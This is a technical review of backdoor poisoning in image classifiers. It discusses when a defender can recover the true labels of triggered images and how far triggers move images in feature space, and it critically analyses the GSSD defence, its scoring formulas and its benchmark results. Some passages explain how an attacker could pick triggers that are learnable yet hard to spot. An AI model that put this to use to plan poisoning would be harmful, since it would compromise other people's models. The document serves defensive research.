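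The claim that a perfect model keeps the backdoor has two exceptions. Adap-Patch leaves two thirds of its triggered training images with their true labels, so a model that isolated the trigger perfectly would learn from more triggered trucks labelled "truck" than "airplane". This doesn't guarantee recovery, because the test-time trigger is stronger. In a clean-label attack, the training set contains no triggered trucks, so a triggered truck has zero density under both labels and Bayes' rule gives no answer. The prediction then depends on how the model extrapolates from triggered airplanes and ordinary trucks.

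### Where recovery can come from

If the attacker has relabelled every triggered training image, a defender needs features that the trigger does not change, a density model too simple to fit the poisoned images, or information from outside the dataset.

*Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) reports that a network trained on the poisoned labels ties the trigger to the target class more strongly than it ties ordinary content to the true class, so $\lambda$ is large. The self-supervised features that Sabolić and colleagues use should keep $\lambda$ smaller. But features that ignore small marks lose information when those marks carry meaning. On German roads, for example, diagonal strokes through a speed-limit sign mean that the limit has ended, and features that ignored the strokes would confuse this sign with the one that sets the limit.

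*Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019) takes the features of a network already trained on partly wrong labels and fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) density to each class, with the same spread for all classes. To estimate the centres and spread, the method finds the most compact subset of images in each class and ignores the rest. Suppose this excludes all the triggered images from the airplane class. If the trigger's effect is also unrelated to content, adding the trigger to a truck image moves it away from both class centres by the same amount, so the choice between truck and airplane depends only on the content.

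The method was designed for ordinary labelling errors, and a backdoor can make it fail. In the CIFAR-10 example, half of the images labelled airplane are triggered, about the largest fraction of outliers that any estimator of this kind can tolerate. If the triggered images form a tight cluster in feature space, they may make up the most compact half, and the method would discard the real airplanes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only 9% of the images labelled airplane are triggered, so the risk is much smaller.

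*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes the idea of a model "too simple to fit the poison" for binary classifiers. It defines memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a family of classifiers can label arbitrarily while still labelling all normal data correctly. A backdoor attack that meets the paper's definition of success exists exactly when the capacity for the available triggers is at least one. For example, if the data lie in $s$ dimensions of a $d$-dimensional space, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d-s$ against triggers that add a fixed shift, because their weights in the unused dimensions do not affect clean data.

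The guarantee at zero capacity is weaker than it sounds, because their definition of a successful attack requires some classifier in the family to fit both the clean and poisoned training data without error. A model that can't do this might still misclassify triggered or clean images.

Simplicity can also reduce accuracy on clean data. A class such as "airplane" contains jets, biplanes and seaplanes, and a model that ignores small unusual groups may ignore the seaplanes along with the poisoned examples.

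Outside knowledge can be trusted images, a description of the likely triggers, or a model trained on other data. *DEFUSE* (2026) lets its defender use public models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and the feature network DINOv2, although it aims to flag triggered inputs, not relabel them. If the defender can fit the density of airplanes to images the attacker never touched, that density is no longer a mixture.

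### Can a backdoor be told from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defence needs assumptions of this kind, because a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender knows something about the structure of the data or the attack. They support the claim with examples rather than a formal proof, and each of its premises is open to some objection.

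They assume that a trigger is a feature like any other. They define a feature as any function that assigns 1 or 0 to an image, such as "contains cat ears", so "contains the black-and-white square" is also a feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also describes triggers as added features that correlate with the target class.

One objection is that the definition covers only the image and not its label. In a poisoned-label attack, the square appears on trucks, frogs and ships that are all labelled "airplane", and a natural feature rarely contradicts the rest of the image so consistently. This is fair, but it assumes that the defender can recognise trucks, frogs and ships without relying on their labels. It also doesn't help against clean-label attacks.

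Khaddaj and colleagues' next premise is that an attacker can choose a trigger that already occurs in ordinary data. In an ImageNet demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images at test time then pushed the classifier towards "cat". The altered photographs are plausible and correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them.

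But the hat example shows only that some triggers are hard to distinguish from natural features. A detector that fails on hats may still catch a checkerboard square. The paper describes the pasted hats as only "somewhat" realistic, though better editing would probably fix that.

Khaddaj and colleagues add that backdoors can exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data.

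The tennis ball is a weak example, since the photograph does contain a tennis ball. Antlers on a frog are a better one, because most people would still call the animal a frog. An investigator looking for the culprit could reasonably object that a natural weakness isn't an attack and that a tampering detector should ignore it. But to a user who wants the label "frog", it makes no difference how the network learned to rely on antlers.

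The last premise is that we have almost no formal description of how natural images are distributed. Classical methods for removing planted outliers rely on one, such as the assumption that clean data roughly follow a bell curve. The obvious reply is that a defender can use knowledge of the distribution without a formula for it, and large image generators now contain a great deal of that knowledge.

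Even complete knowledge of clean data is not enough to detect every attack. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a detector that is given the training set and the exact distribution of clean data. If there are infinitely many possible data points and the backdoored data may overlap even slightly with the clean data, every such detector does no better than a coin toss in at least one case.

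If backdoored images look exactly like a secret one-in-a-thousand subset of normal images, a dataset with some extra images from that subset looks normal until images start to repeat. The training set needed to detect the backdoor therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible images. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the number of training images needed has more than 3,000 digits. The exception is when clean and backdoored data don't overlap at all, which makes detection possible. A data point here can include the label, so a truck labelled "airplane" may fall outside the clean data even if the truck image alone doesn't.

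So Khaddaj and colleagues' conclusion holds for a detector that must work against every attack. It doesn't rule out a detector that works against the attacks people actually use, and they built one themselves. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning that adding one more training image with the trigger changes the model's output on similar images more than adding one with any other equally common feature would. To measure feature strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack settings.

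The first measurements supported the assumption in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, where 5% of the data was poisoned, half the dataset already contained so many triggered images that adding more had no effect, so the measured strength was about zero. Using subsets of 30% instead solved the problem, but a real defender might not know that anything was wrong.

Models retrained without the highest-scoring images classified between 83% and 85% of triggered validation images correctly in all eight settings, close to the accuracy on clean images. These figures include images from the target class. ISPL, a rival defence that assumes poisoned images don't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better in six settings. In a clean-label setting where that assumption fits less well, it recovered only 71%, compared with 85% for the strongest-feature method.

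### What the argument means for recovery

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is about detection, which is a different task from recovery. A classifier whose features don't respond to the trigger labels a triggered truck "truck" without deciding whether the trigger is malicious. It would likewise label a frog with antlers "frog", even if the antlers are a natural feature that misleads other classifiers. The argument therefore doesn't show that recovery is impossible whenever detection is.

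A similar argument applies to recovery. Take a set of traffic-sign photographs in which every speed-limit sign with diagonal strokes carries the label "end of limit". The strokes could be a trigger, in which case an attacker changed the labels, or they could be part of the sign, in which case the labels are correct. The dataset is identical in both cases, but the correct label for a new sign with strokes is different. No method that uses only the dataset can be right in both cases, however good its features or density model.

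Manoj and Blum remove this ambiguity by defining triggers so that they never change the true label of a normal image. In part of the paper, they also assume that the learner knows which triggers are possible. Under these assumptions, they prove that removing enough poisoned images for safe training is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that gives the true label under every possible trigger. A defender who knows the possible triggers can therefore hope to do both. The proof concerns how much data the tasks need, and the computation may still be impractical.

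*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies two-class classifiers in which an attacker changes the answer for one input, the trigger, and very few others. The defender sees a classifier and an input and must say whether the input is the trigger. If the attacker can choose the trigger freely, the original and altered classifiers can be mirror images of each other, and defence is impossible. Defence becomes possible if the trigger is chosen at random and the attacker changes few enough answers relative to the complexity of the classifiers.

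The defender learns from a random sample of the classifier's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones, and predicts the original label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. With two classes, detecting a wrong answer also reveals the right one, but with ten classes it leaves nine candidates. The method also works only if very few answers are altered. If 10% of a training set is poisoned, even a random sample of seven images will more often than not contain a poisoned one. The positive result doesn't carry over directly to the attackers in this literature, because they choose their own triggers.

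*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers (modulo $n$) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, then asks it to add the two results. Each query looks random, so it will probably avoid the bad inputs. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

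The paper extends this idea to models whose true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, among other cases. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker did to the model, but must know the structure of the true labels. For photographs, nobody knows a rule for working out the label of one truck from a model's outputs on random unrelated images. The guarantee is also weaker than exact recovery. The defended model's outputs are accurate on average and nearly independent of any backdoor, but the output for a particular input may still be wrong.

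## How far a trigger moves an image from its class

A generative classifier that works in feature space can recover the class of a triggered image only if the trigger leaves the image's features close to their original values. People can't reliably judge this by looking at the image, because some obvious triggers hardly move the features and some that people miss move them a long way.

### Three kinds of visual effect

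A trigger's "visual effect" can mean how noticeable it is to a person, how much it changes the pixel values, or how far it moves the image's features.

Measuring noticeability requires a test with people. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, 20 participants learned what triggers usually look like and then tried to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five. They were wrong nearly 80% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The other two effects are distances between the original and triggered images, one calculated from pixel values and the other from features.

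A trigger can change pixels all over an image and still be hard to notice. WaNet's warp is an example. A small patch changes only a few pixels, but people in Nguyen and Tran's inspection test missed warped images much more often than patched ones. They missed just 1.4% of blended images. The researchers' explanation is that people easily spot something that doesn't belong in a picture but are bad at noticing slight changes of shape. The participants also mistook 17.4% of the clean images for warped ones, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses.

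Two triggers can also change the pixels by the same amount and move the features by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets trigger used by Sabolić and colleagues in 2024 is a 2 × 2 square, which changes 12 colour values by at most 255 each. Their Label-Consistent attack adds adversarial noise, which is noise designed to mislead a classifier. It can change all 3,072 values, but none by more than 16. The largest possible distance between the original and altered pixels is almost the same:

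$$255\sqrt{12} \approx 883, \qquad 16\sqrt{3072} \approx 887.$$

The square barely moves the image's self-supervised features, while the images with adversarial noise have features far from those of all clean images. The Label-Consistent attack also stamps a 3 × 3 pattern in each corner, so the noise may not account for all of the movement. A more noticeable trigger doesn't always move the features further, since the square is visible and the noise is faint.

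Automatic measures of similarity can also disagree. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) compared triggered CIFAR-10 images with their originals using two such measures, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a standard image network computes, and equals 0 for identical images.

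| Trigger | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 3 × 3 patch | 0.942 | 0.018 |
| WaNet | 0.943 | 0.007 |
| Blend, ratio 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.019 |

Blend does much more damage than the patch by SSIM, but about the same by LPIPS. Abad and colleagues write that people can generally perceive a change when LPIPS exceeds 0.5. All three triggers are far below that, but people caught more than 90% of the patched and blended images in Nguyen and Tran's test, so a low LPIPS doesn't mean that a trigger will go unnoticed.

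How far a trigger moves an image's features also depends on which network computes them. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of the traces that backdoors leave in images, features and network weights, takes its features from the backdoored model. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out even more in feature space than BadNets or Blend. A backdoored model has learned to respond to the trigger, so we can't infer from its features how far the same triggers move self-supervised features.

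### Non-disruptive and disruptive triggers

Sabolić and colleagues classify attacks by how they affect self-supervised features. An attack is non-disruptive if the features of the poisoned images resemble their original class more than the target class. It is disruptive if the poisoned images are less similar to all clean images than clean images of different classes are to each other. A truck image altered by a disruptive attack would be further from clean truck images than a clean truck image is from a frog image.

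These definitions overlap and leave a gap. An image that is far from everything, but slightly nearer to the trucks than to the airplanes, fits both. One that is among the airplanes fits neither, and the attack in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* is designed to move images there. For recovering labels, a more useful definition of "non-disruptive" is the stricter one that the features stay close to those of the source class.

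Sabolić and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10 images without their labels, then mapped the features in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The poisoned images lie with their original classes on the BadNets map, but apart from the clean data on the map for the Label-Consistent attack. Sabolić and colleagues report that Blend, WaNet, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend behave like BadNets.

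Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two can distort distances, so they also measured distances in the full feature space. They compared three sets of distances:

- between the same image before and after adding the BadNets trigger
- between different images of the same class
- between images of different classes

The trigger was reported to have a minimal effect, with triggered images remaining much more similar to their original class than to the target class. This comparison covers only BadNets with the 2 × 2 square, so the evidence for the other attacks is weaker.

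We would expect this result if SimCLR mostly ignores small marks. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* points out that the false label then disagrees with the labels of the image's neighbours. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* also found BadNets images near their true classes on a map of SimCLR features.

### A bigger patch on bigger photographs

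Attacks with the same name can belong to different categories. For ImageNet-30, a set of photographs in 30 classes, Sabolić and colleagues replaced the 2 × 2 square with a 32 × 32 Apple logo. They still called the attack BadNets, but it was now disruptive. The logo covers 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph, while the square covers 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) offers a possible explanation. A rigid patch looks much the same in the two altered versions of an image that methods like SimCLR compare, so the network can match them by learning to detect the patch. The logo may provide such a shortcut. A tiny square in the very corner is less useful because random crops often cut it off.

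The two experiments also differ in resolution, classes and number of images, so they don't prove that patch size is the cause. The poisoning rate may also matter, since SimCLR trains on the poisoned images. Sabolić and colleagues call the ImageNet-30 attack "strong" and tested their check for disruptive poisoning on it at rates of 10% to 20%. They appear to have used their check for non-disruptive poisoning at 1% and 5%, although those results are labelled inconsistently.

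Whether a trigger is disruptive therefore depends on the trigger, the data and the features together. Sabolić and colleagues (2025) write that poisoned-label attacks stay near the clean data because they use minimal triggers. This is true of their CIFAR-10 examples, but not of their earlier result with the logo.

### Why clean-label attacks tend to be disruptive

Turner and colleagues' failed attack showed that a trigger has little effect on training images that the network can already classify correctly. A clean-label attacker therefore has to make the airplane harder to recognise or use a strong trigger. Self-supervised features summarise the content that the attacker is trying to damage, so the attack is likely to change them too.

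The 2025 paper by Sabolić and colleagues describes this as pushing poisoned images away from the region that clean data occupy. Their maps show it for three clean-label attacks: Label-Consistent, SIG (which overlays wavy stripes) and the more recent CLBA. Removing the most distant group of images before training gives some further support, since it lowered the success rate of all three attacks, from 89.3% to 14.1% for CLBA. This would be unlikely if the poisoned images were mixed in with ordinary airplanes.

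The evidence is mixed. On a map in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, the images poisoned by the Label-Consistent attack lie close to their true class. That map also uses SimCLR features, but it flattens them with a different method, t-SNE. This could explain the disagreement, as could differences in the training or the strength of the noise. Two maps aren't enough to settle the question.

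Some clean-label attacks may cause no disruption. The hidden-trigger attack of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash produces poisoned images whose features resemble those of triggered images from the source class, so the poisoned images lie near clean ones whenever the triggered images do.

In the Label-Consistent attack, only the training images carry the adversarial noise. At test time, the attacker adds just the corner patterns to an image of a truck, so nothing else weakens the evidence that it is a truck. The poisoned training images could therefore lie far from all clean data while triggered test images stay near their source classes, so we can't tell from a map of the training images whether a test image's true label is recoverable.

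### What a density model can infer

| Position of the triggered image's features | What the class densities support |
|---|---|
| Close to the source class | The source class |
| Far from all clean images | That the image fits no class |
| Among the target class | The attacker's label |

When the trigger is non-disruptive, a triggered truck image lies among clean truck images in feature space, and these outnumber the relabelled ones at ordinary poisoning rates. The defence therefore recovers the label "truck" unless the features respond strongly to the trigger.

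Sabolić and colleagues tested this on suspect training images from CIFAR-10. Their density models recovered the original label in 92.6% of cases for BadNets, 88.3% for Blend, 90.3% for WaNet and 92.6% for ISSBA, but only 42.1% for Adap-Patch and 36.5% for Adap-Blend, although the defence treats both as non-disruptive. They attribute the lower figures to these two attacks making poisoned images more similar to the target class.

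Part of the shortfall may come from how many images the defence selects. The two attacks relabel only 1% of the training set, or 500 images, so about 5,500 images carry the airplane label. The defence selects 15% of them, about 825, for relabelling and never assigns them the label "airplane". At least 325 of these must be real airplanes, so they will receive a wrong label. If the reported accuracy counts every selected image, it can't exceed 61% even if the defence recovers the true label of every poisoned image. The low figures therefore don't show that the triggers moved the images far from their source classes.

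When the trigger is disruptive, only the target class, airplane, has much density at the image's position, so Bayes' rule gives "airplane". If we exclude airplane and choose the best of the remaining classes, we are comparing densities in a region where none of those classes has data. The result depends on how each model extrapolates, so it's weak evidence for any class. Sabolić and colleagues relabel images only when their checks classify the poisoning as non-disruptive.

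A person can still recognise the original class of a photograph when a logo covers 2% of it, and a different feature network might too. The density model fails because its features no longer place the image near others of its class.

An image that fits no class may still be clean. For example, a photograph of a truck from an unusual angle may lie far from the other trucks. A large group of such images under one label is much more suspicious. A defender can look for such a group in the training set, but at test time there may be only a single image to judge.

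### Which directions and sizes make a backdoor work

The 2023 analysis by Wang and colleagues asks which shifts a model can learn as a trigger. They consider two classes and an attacker who adds the same shift to a fixed share of the inputs, then labels them all as the target class. The inputs can be pixels or features. They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast as the errors of a model trained on clean data. (An error on a triggered input here means failing to give the attacker's label.)

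For a fixed poisoning rate, success depends on how much the triggered inputs overlap with clean ones. Where they overlap, the model receives contradictory labels for similar inputs. Wang and colleagues measure the overlap along the direction of the trigger. If the shift has length $s$, they take the share of clean inputs that lie at least $s/4$ from their class centre in that direction. For a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, this share shrinks roughly as

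$$e^{-s^2/(32\sigma^2)}.$$

So for a given length, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least. The formula also gives the size the attacker needs. If a clean model's errors shrink as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of training inputs and $\gamma$ is a positive constant, the overlap must shrink at least that fast, so $s$ must grow in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\ln n}$. This growth is slow, since going from 1,000 to 50,000 training inputs raises $\sqrt{\ln n}$ by only 25%. Their result that a shift of any size works in directions without any spread is the limiting case.

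The guarantee also sets a condition on triggers that point from the target class towards the other class. If such a trigger points exactly along the line between the class centres, its length must be at least four times the distance between them. A shorter trigger could move images from the target class in among those of the other class, where their labels would conflict. This minimum does not apply to a trigger at right angles to the line.

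A trigger whose shift is too short by this standard may still work most of the time. The standard concerns how fast errors shrink, and an attacker may accept a backdoor that works on 80% of images.

Wang and colleagues' experiments support the claim about size. When they raised the pixel value of a corner patch from 15 to 30 on CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images classified as the target class rose from 87% to 99%.

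The evidence on direction from real images is less convincing. WaNet, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend caused larger relative changes than BadNets in dimensions with little variation, which was taken to confirm that these attacks are effective. But when Sabolić and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and used no defence, BadNets was the most effective of the four, with an attack success rate of almost 100%, compared with 81% for Adap-Patch, 65% for Adap-Blend and 60% for WaNet. The comparison of relative changes therefore can't confirm the theory. BadNets' success doesn't contradict the theory either, because the theory compares directions for triggers of equal length, and a high-contrast patch is a long shift in pixel space.

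### Can a trigger be learnable and non-disruptive?

An attacker may want a trigger that a network can easily learn but that leaves images near their source class, so they don't stand out as outliers. This is easy to arrange in pixel space because natural images vary very little in many directions. If the self-supervised features ignore the trigger, the attack is also non-disruptive. But a density model on those features can then recover the source class, so the attack avoids outlier detection but doesn't prevent label recovery.

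An attacker who also wants to defeat recovery needs a trigger that moves the features a small distance in a direction where clean images hardly vary. Suppose each image has 512 independent features, all with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ within a class. Two random images of the class are then typically $\sqrt{2 \times 512}\,\sigma = 32\sigma$ apart. A trigger that moves every image by $3\sigma$ in one direction covers only 9% of that distance, so a triggered truck image is still much closer to its original than to another typical truck image. Yet with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a shift of about this size is enough to make an exact density model return the attacker's class.

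This limits what we can learn from the distances measured for BadNets. They show that the trigger moves images only slightly compared with the differences within a class, but not whether it moves them in a direction where clean images hardly vary. The relabelling accuracy of 92.6% is better evidence that the trigger doesn't prevent that particular density model from recovering the true label.

Some evidence suggests that triggers leave a learnable trace even in features learned from other data. Sabolić and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images. It assigned the target class to 5.2% of BadNets images and 17.8% of Blend images. Its clean accuracy was above 97%, so ordinary mistakes can explain only about three percentage points of either figure. The classifier must have learned some of the trigger, particularly for Blend.

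An attacker edits pixels, so they can't directly choose a direction in feature space. The same edit can move the features of a truck and a frog by different amounts and in different directions. Wang and colleagues assume the same shift for every input. To approximate that in feature space, the attacker would have to optimise the trigger against a copy of the defender's network or a similar network.

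## Modelling each class separately in feature space

The generative self-supervised defence (GSSD), which Sabolić and colleagues published in 2024, fits a separate density model to the training images with each label. It uses these models to find the target class and to identify and relabel suspicious images. It then trains an ordinary discriminative classifier on the corrected data. At test time, it uses only this classifier.

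The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a feature network on the images without their labels.
2. Fit a density model to the features of each label's images.
3. Test every label for signs of poisoning, to find the target class.
4. Rank the images with that label by how suspicious they are, and split them into suspect, uncertain and clean.
5. Train a classifier on the clean images and on all images with other labels.
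6. Relabel the suspect images and fine-tune the classifier on them.

### Why features and not pixels

The feature network is a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network that turns each image into 512 numbers. Sabolić and colleagues train it with SimCLR on the poisoned images for 100 passes through the data.

Modelling the pixels directly would avoid this step, but models fitted to pixels can give higher densities to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues showed this in 2018 with models fitted to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, using photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Sabolić and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using features.

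One cause is that a pixel density depends heavily on how easily each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours, so a smooth picture gets a high density almost regardless of the object in it. Another is that the point of highest density may be nothing like the data. If 3,072 independent values each follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero. It is about $e^{1536}$ times as high there as at a typical sample, yet practically no samples fall nearby.

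This flaw would affect relabelling in GSSD less than any step that checks whether an image fits any class at all. Smoothness raises an image's density under every class, so much of the effect cancels when relabelling compares two classes for the same image. Using features instead of pixels should reduce the problem because features describe content more than texture, but 512 dimensions is still a lot, and the paper has no experiment with pixel densities for comparison.

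### A small normalizing flow for each label

A normalizing flow is an invertible function that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one. Suppose $g$ turns the features $z$ into $u = g(z)$, and the results follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the original features:

$$p(z) = p(u)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial u}{\partial z}\right|.$$

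The first factor is the density of $u$ under the bell curve. The second corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z$. For example, if adult heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, then $u = (z-170)/10$ follows a standard bell curve. The curve's peak is about 0.4, but 10 cm of height becomes one unit of $u$, so the density at 170 cm is $0.4/10 = 0.04$ per centimetre.

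The determinant is expensive to compute for an arbitrary function of 512 variables, so flows use layers that make it easy. An affine coupling layer splits the features into two halves, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and computes

$$u_1 = z_1, \qquad u_2 = z_2 \odot e^{a(z_1)} + b(z_1),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are small neural networks. The first half passes through unchanged, so we can always recompute $a$ and $b$ and reverse the step. The logarithm of the determinant is just the sum of the values in $a(z_1)$.

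Each flow in GSSD has only two such layers, each with a simple rescaling step. Training adjusts the flow for label $y$ to maximise the average of $\log p_y(z)$ over the images with that label. On CIFAR-10, fitting and applying all ten flows took 15 minutes out of a total of about 100.

### Finding the target class

GSSD first looks for non-disruptive poisoning, where triggered images stay near their source classes. If airplane is the target class, its flow has learned from some trucks, frogs and ships, so it should give images with other labels a higher density than a clean label's flow would. For each label, the defence calculates

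$$S_{\text{ND}}^{y} = \text{average of } \log p_y(z) \text{ over all images whose label is not } y,$$

and treats the label as poisoned if the average exceeds 0.6. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates from 1% to 20%, every threshold tried between 0.4 and 0.8 picked out airplane and no other class. The paper doesn't explain the scale of these numbers. A log-density depends on the units of the features, so the threshold presumably applies to rescaled values.

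The check for disruptive poisoning uses the highest density that an image has under any label but its own:

$$v_y(z) = \max_{y' \neq y} p_{y'}(z).$$

A real airplane looks a little like a bird or a ship, but an image altered by a disruptive attack doesn't resemble any other class, so its value is close to zero. The values for a poisoned label therefore form two separate groups. GSSD plots them in a histogram, takes the lowest bar to the left of 0.75 as the boundary between the groups, and calculates the share $S_{\text{D}}^{y}$ of the label's images with values below it.

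The preprint is inconsistent about how to use this share. In one sentence a label counts as poisoned if the share exceeds a threshold, and in another if the share is below it. "Exceeds" must be right, because poisoning adds images with low values, and Sabolić and colleagues interpret the threshold as the minimum fraction of poisoned images.

Their experiments with the Label-Consistent attack confirm this. At a poisoning rate of 0.65%, the attacker alters 325 of the 5,000 airplanes, or 6.5%. The defence caught the target class at thresholds of 1% and 5% but missed it at 10% and 20%. When the attacker altered a quarter of the airplanes, the defence caught the class at all four thresholds. Under the opposite rule, raising the threshold could only have flagged more classes.

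The default threshold is 5%. False alarms are possible. On ImageNet-30, two less suitable settings for the histogram boundary flagged the mosque class as well as acorn, the real target.

### Which way the suspicion score runs

Once GSSD has found the target class, it ranks that label's images by the ratio

$$s_y(z) = \frac{p_y(z)}{\max_{y' \neq y} p_{y'}(z)}.$$

A triggered truck labelled "airplane" has a ratio of 1/18 if the trigger doesn't affect its features and the attacker has poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, because those features are 18 times as likely under "truck" as under "airplane". A real airplane normally has a ratio above 1, so low values are suspicious when the poisoning is non-disruptive. When the poisoning is disruptive, the altered image has almost no density under any other label. This makes the denominator tiny and the ratio very large, so high values are suspicious.

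The preprint has both directions the wrong way round. It then defines a final score $\sigma$ that is supposed to be higher for poisoned images, but the printed formula would make it lower for them. The version that follows from the definitions is

$$\sigma_y(z) = \begin{cases} 1/s_y(z) & \text{if the poisoning is non-disruptive,}\\ s_y(z) & \text{if it is disruptive.}\end{cases}$$

Inverting the printed ratio would fix both errors, so they look like a slip in the write-up. If the experiments had ranked the images backwards, the defence would have treated the poisoned ones as clean and kept them, and its results could hardly have been so good.

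### Splitting, relabelling and retraining

For non-disruptive poisoning, GSSD treats the most suspicious 15% of the target label's images as poisoned and the least suspicious 30% as clean, and ignores the rest. In the CIFAR-10 example with 10% poisoning, the airplane label has 10,000 images, so GSSD treats 1,500 as poisoned and 3,000 as clean, and ignores the other 5,500.

Each suspect image then gets the label

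$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \neq y} p_{y'}(z),$$

which is the densest class other than the one it came with. Excluding the current label makes sense for a poisoned image, but it guarantees a wrong answer for any real airplane among the suspects. If the poisoning is disruptive, GSSD keeps only the cleanest 15% and doesn't relabel anything.

Finally, a new ResNet-18 trains for 200 passes on the clean images and all images with another label, then for two passes on the relabelled images at a much lower learning rate.

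The fixed percentages can't suit every dataset. ImageNet-30 has 1,300 training images per class, and poisoning 10% of the set adds 3,900 triggered images to the acorn label, for a total of 5,200. The "clean" 30% would be 1,560 images, so it would include at least 260 triggered ones even if the ranking were perfect. At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 5,500 images labelled "airplane" are real, but GSSD keeps only 1,650.

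### Results on three datasets

Sabolić and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, ISSBA, Label-Consistent, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. They report an average ASR of 0.48% for GSSD and an average clean accuracy of 92.6%, although the seven accuracies in their table average 92.8%. They also tested BadNets, Blend and WaNet on ImageNet-30 and on VGGFace2-30, a set of photographs of 30 people.

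The comparison includes ABL, DBD, ASD and NAD. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model on trusted images, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy does. NAD and ASD need a few images known to be clean, while GSSD needs none.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet-30 accuracy | ImageNet-30 ASR | VGGFace2-30 accuracy | VGGFace2-30 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
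| GSSD | 92.6% | 0.48% | 93.9% | 0.59% | 94.8% | 0.22% |
| DBD | 90.2% | 15.05% | 90.7% | 0.53% | 89.2% | 0.01% |
| ABL | 88.4% | 12.76% | 93.1% | 0.57% | 93.5% | 3.18% |
| ASD | 93.1% | 28.87% | 89.8% | 4.89% | 96.5% | 64.94% |
| NAD | 85.6% | 4.27% | 91.1% | 0.50% | 52.4% | 6.00% |

(The paper prints 1.71% for ABL's ASR on ImageNet-30, but that is the sum of its three results, not their average.)

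GSSD's main strength is its combination of low ASR and high clean accuracy on all three datasets. However, three of the four rival defences had a marginally lower ASR on ImageNet-30, and DBD had a lower ASR on the face dataset, so the claim that GSSD consistently has the lowest ASR is incorrect.

GSSD's large lead on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from Adap-Blend, against which DBD had an ASR of 99.97% and ABL 81.93%. Over the other six attacks, the average ASR is 0.9% for DBD, 1.2% for ABL and 0.5% for GSSD. Adap-Blend is still an important test, because it was designed to defeat defences that look for separate clusters. GSSD reduced its ASR to 0.22%.

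GSSD also kept ASR on CIFAR-10 below 2% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet at poisoning rates from 1% to 20%. At a rate of 1%, clean accuracy was between 91.1% and 91.7%, compared with about 95% without a defence. The small number of airplanes left in the training set may explain part of the loss. The paper gives no accuracies for individual classes, but if the whole loss fell on airplanes, accuracy for that class would be 35 to 40 points lower.

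None of these results measures recovery accuracy. The paper reports only clean accuracy and ASR for the final classifier, so we know that it rarely classifies triggered trucks as airplanes, but not how often it classifies them as trucks.

### How much depends on the features

When the researchers replaced the SimCLR features with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, GSSD mostly stopped working. They also tried CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the internet.

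| Features | BadNets: accuracy / ASR | Blend: accuracy / ASR | WaNet: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.7% / 0.14% | 92.2% / 0.77% | 93.7% / 1.35% |
| CLIP | 91.1% / 0.10% | 93.0% / 0.88% | 94.0% / 0.81% |
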